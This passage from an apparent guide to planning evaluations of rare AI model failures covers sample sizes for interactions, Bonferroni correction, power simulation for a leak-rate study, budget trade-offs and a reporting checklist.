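Two conditions interact when the effect of one depends on the other. For example, length might triple the leak rate when tools work and multiply it by six when they fail, which is an interaction of a factor of two. On the log scale, the interaction is the difference between the two estimates of the length effect, and the main effect is their average. Averaging divides the sum of the estimates by two, so the average has a quarter of the variance of the difference. Detecting an interaction of a factor of two therefore takes four times as many trials as detecting a main effect of that size, or about 32,700 per cell.

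*Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives a total sample size of 664 people for detecting an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations, 2,656 for an interaction of 0.3, and 10,624 for one of 0.15.

Interactions are usually smaller than main effects. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, assumes that an interaction is half the size of the main effect, which requires another fourfold increase in sample size. Under this assumption, a study with 80% power for the main effect has about 10% power for the interaction. For the engineers, an interaction half the size of a threefold effect on the log scale is a factor of 1.7. With 3,250 trials per cell, they would usually miss it, and the statistically significant estimates would average a factor of nearly 7.

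The factor of 16 depends on that assumption. If the effect were confined to one of two equal groups, the interaction would be twice the average effect, and detecting either would take the same sample size.

Whether the two conditions interact depends on the scale. The rates in the table show no interaction on a multiplicative scale. On an additive scale, the fourth cell would have a rate of 0.4% if there were no interaction, so the two conditions together cause 2 more leaks per 1,000 tasks than the sum of their separate effects. The plan should name the scale before anyone sees the data.

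It should also say whether the interaction is the main question. According to Kahan and colleagues, a trial can't serve well both to test the conditions separately and to test their interaction, and many factorial trials meant to test interactions were too small. A study that tests the two conditions separately should still report the leaks in all four cells, with an interval for the interaction, because a strong interaction would make the average effect misleading.

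### The cost of testing many conditions

If the engineers test more conditions, such as the programming language or the time of day, they raise the chance of a false alarm. With five independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps this chance at or below 5% even if the tests are related.

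| Tests | Chance of a false alarm without correction | Level per test with correction | Trials needed, relative to one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 14% | 1.7% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 23% | 1% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% | 1.9 |

The last column comes from replacing 1.96 in the sample-size formula with a larger value. For five tests that value is 2.58, which multiplies the sample size by (2.58 + 0.84)²/(1.96 + 0.84)², or about 1.5. The engineers would then need about 33,800 trials per arm instead of 22,700.

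*Design of a randomized controlled trial of physical training and cancer (Phys-Can)* describes a trial that applied the correction. The trial had three planned tests, for two aspects of an exercise program and their interaction. It needed 67 people in each of its four groups to detect a main effect of two points on a fatigue scale, compared with about 50 without the correction. With 67 per group, it had only about a 22% chance of detecting an interaction of two points.

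The engineers can avoid most of this burden by naming one or two main tests in advance and using everything else to find ideas to test later on new tasks. If they test twenty conditions and report only the significant one, the result will look like a single well-planned study, and readers can detect the omission only if the plan was public.

### Power by simulation

The formulas don't cover tasks whose failure rates vary, effects that differ from task to task and an imperfect grader all at once. Card and colleagues recommend simulation for such cases. The planner writes a program that generates data like those the study will collect, runs the planned test on each simulated dataset, and counts how often the test finds the effect. Adapted to the leak study, the steps are:

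1. Choose the number of tasks k, the runs per task in each condition m, the baseline rate p, the correlation ρ, the ratio R, and τ, the standard deviation of ln R between tasks. Choose the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate for each arm.
2. For each task, draw a baseline leak rate from a beta distribution with parameters p(1 − ρ)/ρ and (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. For p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, these are 0.009 and 8.991.
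3. For each task, draw the logarithm of its own ratio from a normal distribution with mean ln R − τ²/2 and standard deviation τ. Multiply the task's baseline rate by this ratio to get its rate in long conversations. Cap the result at 1, and check that the overall ratio is still close to R.
4. Draw the number of leaks in m short runs and m long runs from binomial distributions with those rates.
5. Apply the grader. Flag each leak with a probability equal to the sensitivity, and each clean run with a probability equal to the false-positive rate. If people will review the flags, remove the false ones at the rate expected of the reviewers.
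6. Run the planned test on the graded counts, including the stopping rule. Record the p-value and the estimated ratio.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 thousands of times. The power is the share of repetitions with a p-value of 0.05 or less and a ratio on the correct side of 1.
8. From the significant results, calculate the type S error rate (the share on the wrong side of 1) and the exaggeration ratio, using the logarithms of the ratios.
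9. Set R = 1 and τ = 0 and repeat. The share of significant results is now the false-alarm rate. If it is well above 5%, change the test before changing the sample size.
10. Repeat for other plausible values of p, ρ, R and τ, and choose a k that gives enough power under the pessimistic ones.

With 10,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. A bigger risk is simulating data that vary less than real data. If every simulated task has the same leak rate, for example, the program will overestimate the real study's power.

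### When the study costs too much

If the company will pay for only 1,000 tasks, which cost about $6,000, the engineers have three reasonable choices. The first is to accept an increase in the smallest ratio the study can reliably detect. With ten runs of each task in each arm, the study has 80% power only for a ratio of about 5 or more. The report should state this limit, because the failure rate could quite possibly have tripled even if the study finds no significant difference.

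The engineers could also test a harsher setting in which leaks are more common, such as tasks that ask for debugging output. If the baseline there were 1%, detecting a tripling would take about 870 independent trials per arm instead of 8,700. They would then need to state how the result applies to normal use, for example by assuming that length multiplies the leak rate by the same factor in both settings. That assumption can't hold at high leak rates, since a 40% rate can't triple. If they can't defend it for the rates they are studying, their claim should cover only tasks that ask for debugging output.

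The engineers could instead drop the comparison and test only whether the leak rate in long conversations is low enough. Suppose the company can accept any rate below 1%. The engineers run about 1,020 different tasks once each and pass the assistant if they confirm no more than four leaks. The test costs about $5,150, and if the true rate is 0.3%, the assistant has an 86% chance of passing. A pass would show that the leak rate in long conversations is acceptable to the company, but not whether length makes leaks more likely.

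The worst option is to run a smaller version of the original study and hope for a large effect. For some failures, no feasible test will be enough, and Kaur argues that evidence from outside the benchmark should then support the claim.

### What to report

Missing details are common in published evaluations. In their survey of human-rating studies, Card and colleagues could not find the total number of raters in 28% of experiments, or the number of items in 7%. A report on rare failures should give:

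- **Counts:** the failures and trials in every arm or cell, including the zeros, with the number of flags that reviewers rejected.
- **Units:** what counts as one trial and one failure, and the population that the tasks came from.
- **Samples per prompt:** the number of different prompts, the runs of each, and how many prompts failed at least once.
- **Correlation:** the ρ assumed in the plan, the ρ estimated from the results, and the clusters used.
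- **Grading:** the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate in each arm, and how the testers measured them.
- **Bounds:** an upper bound for each rate and an interval for each ratio, with the confidence level and whether it is one-sided.
- **Planned effect:** the smallest ratio the study was meant to detect, its power, and the number of tests planned.
- **Stopping rule:** the rule as written before the first run, and any departure from it.
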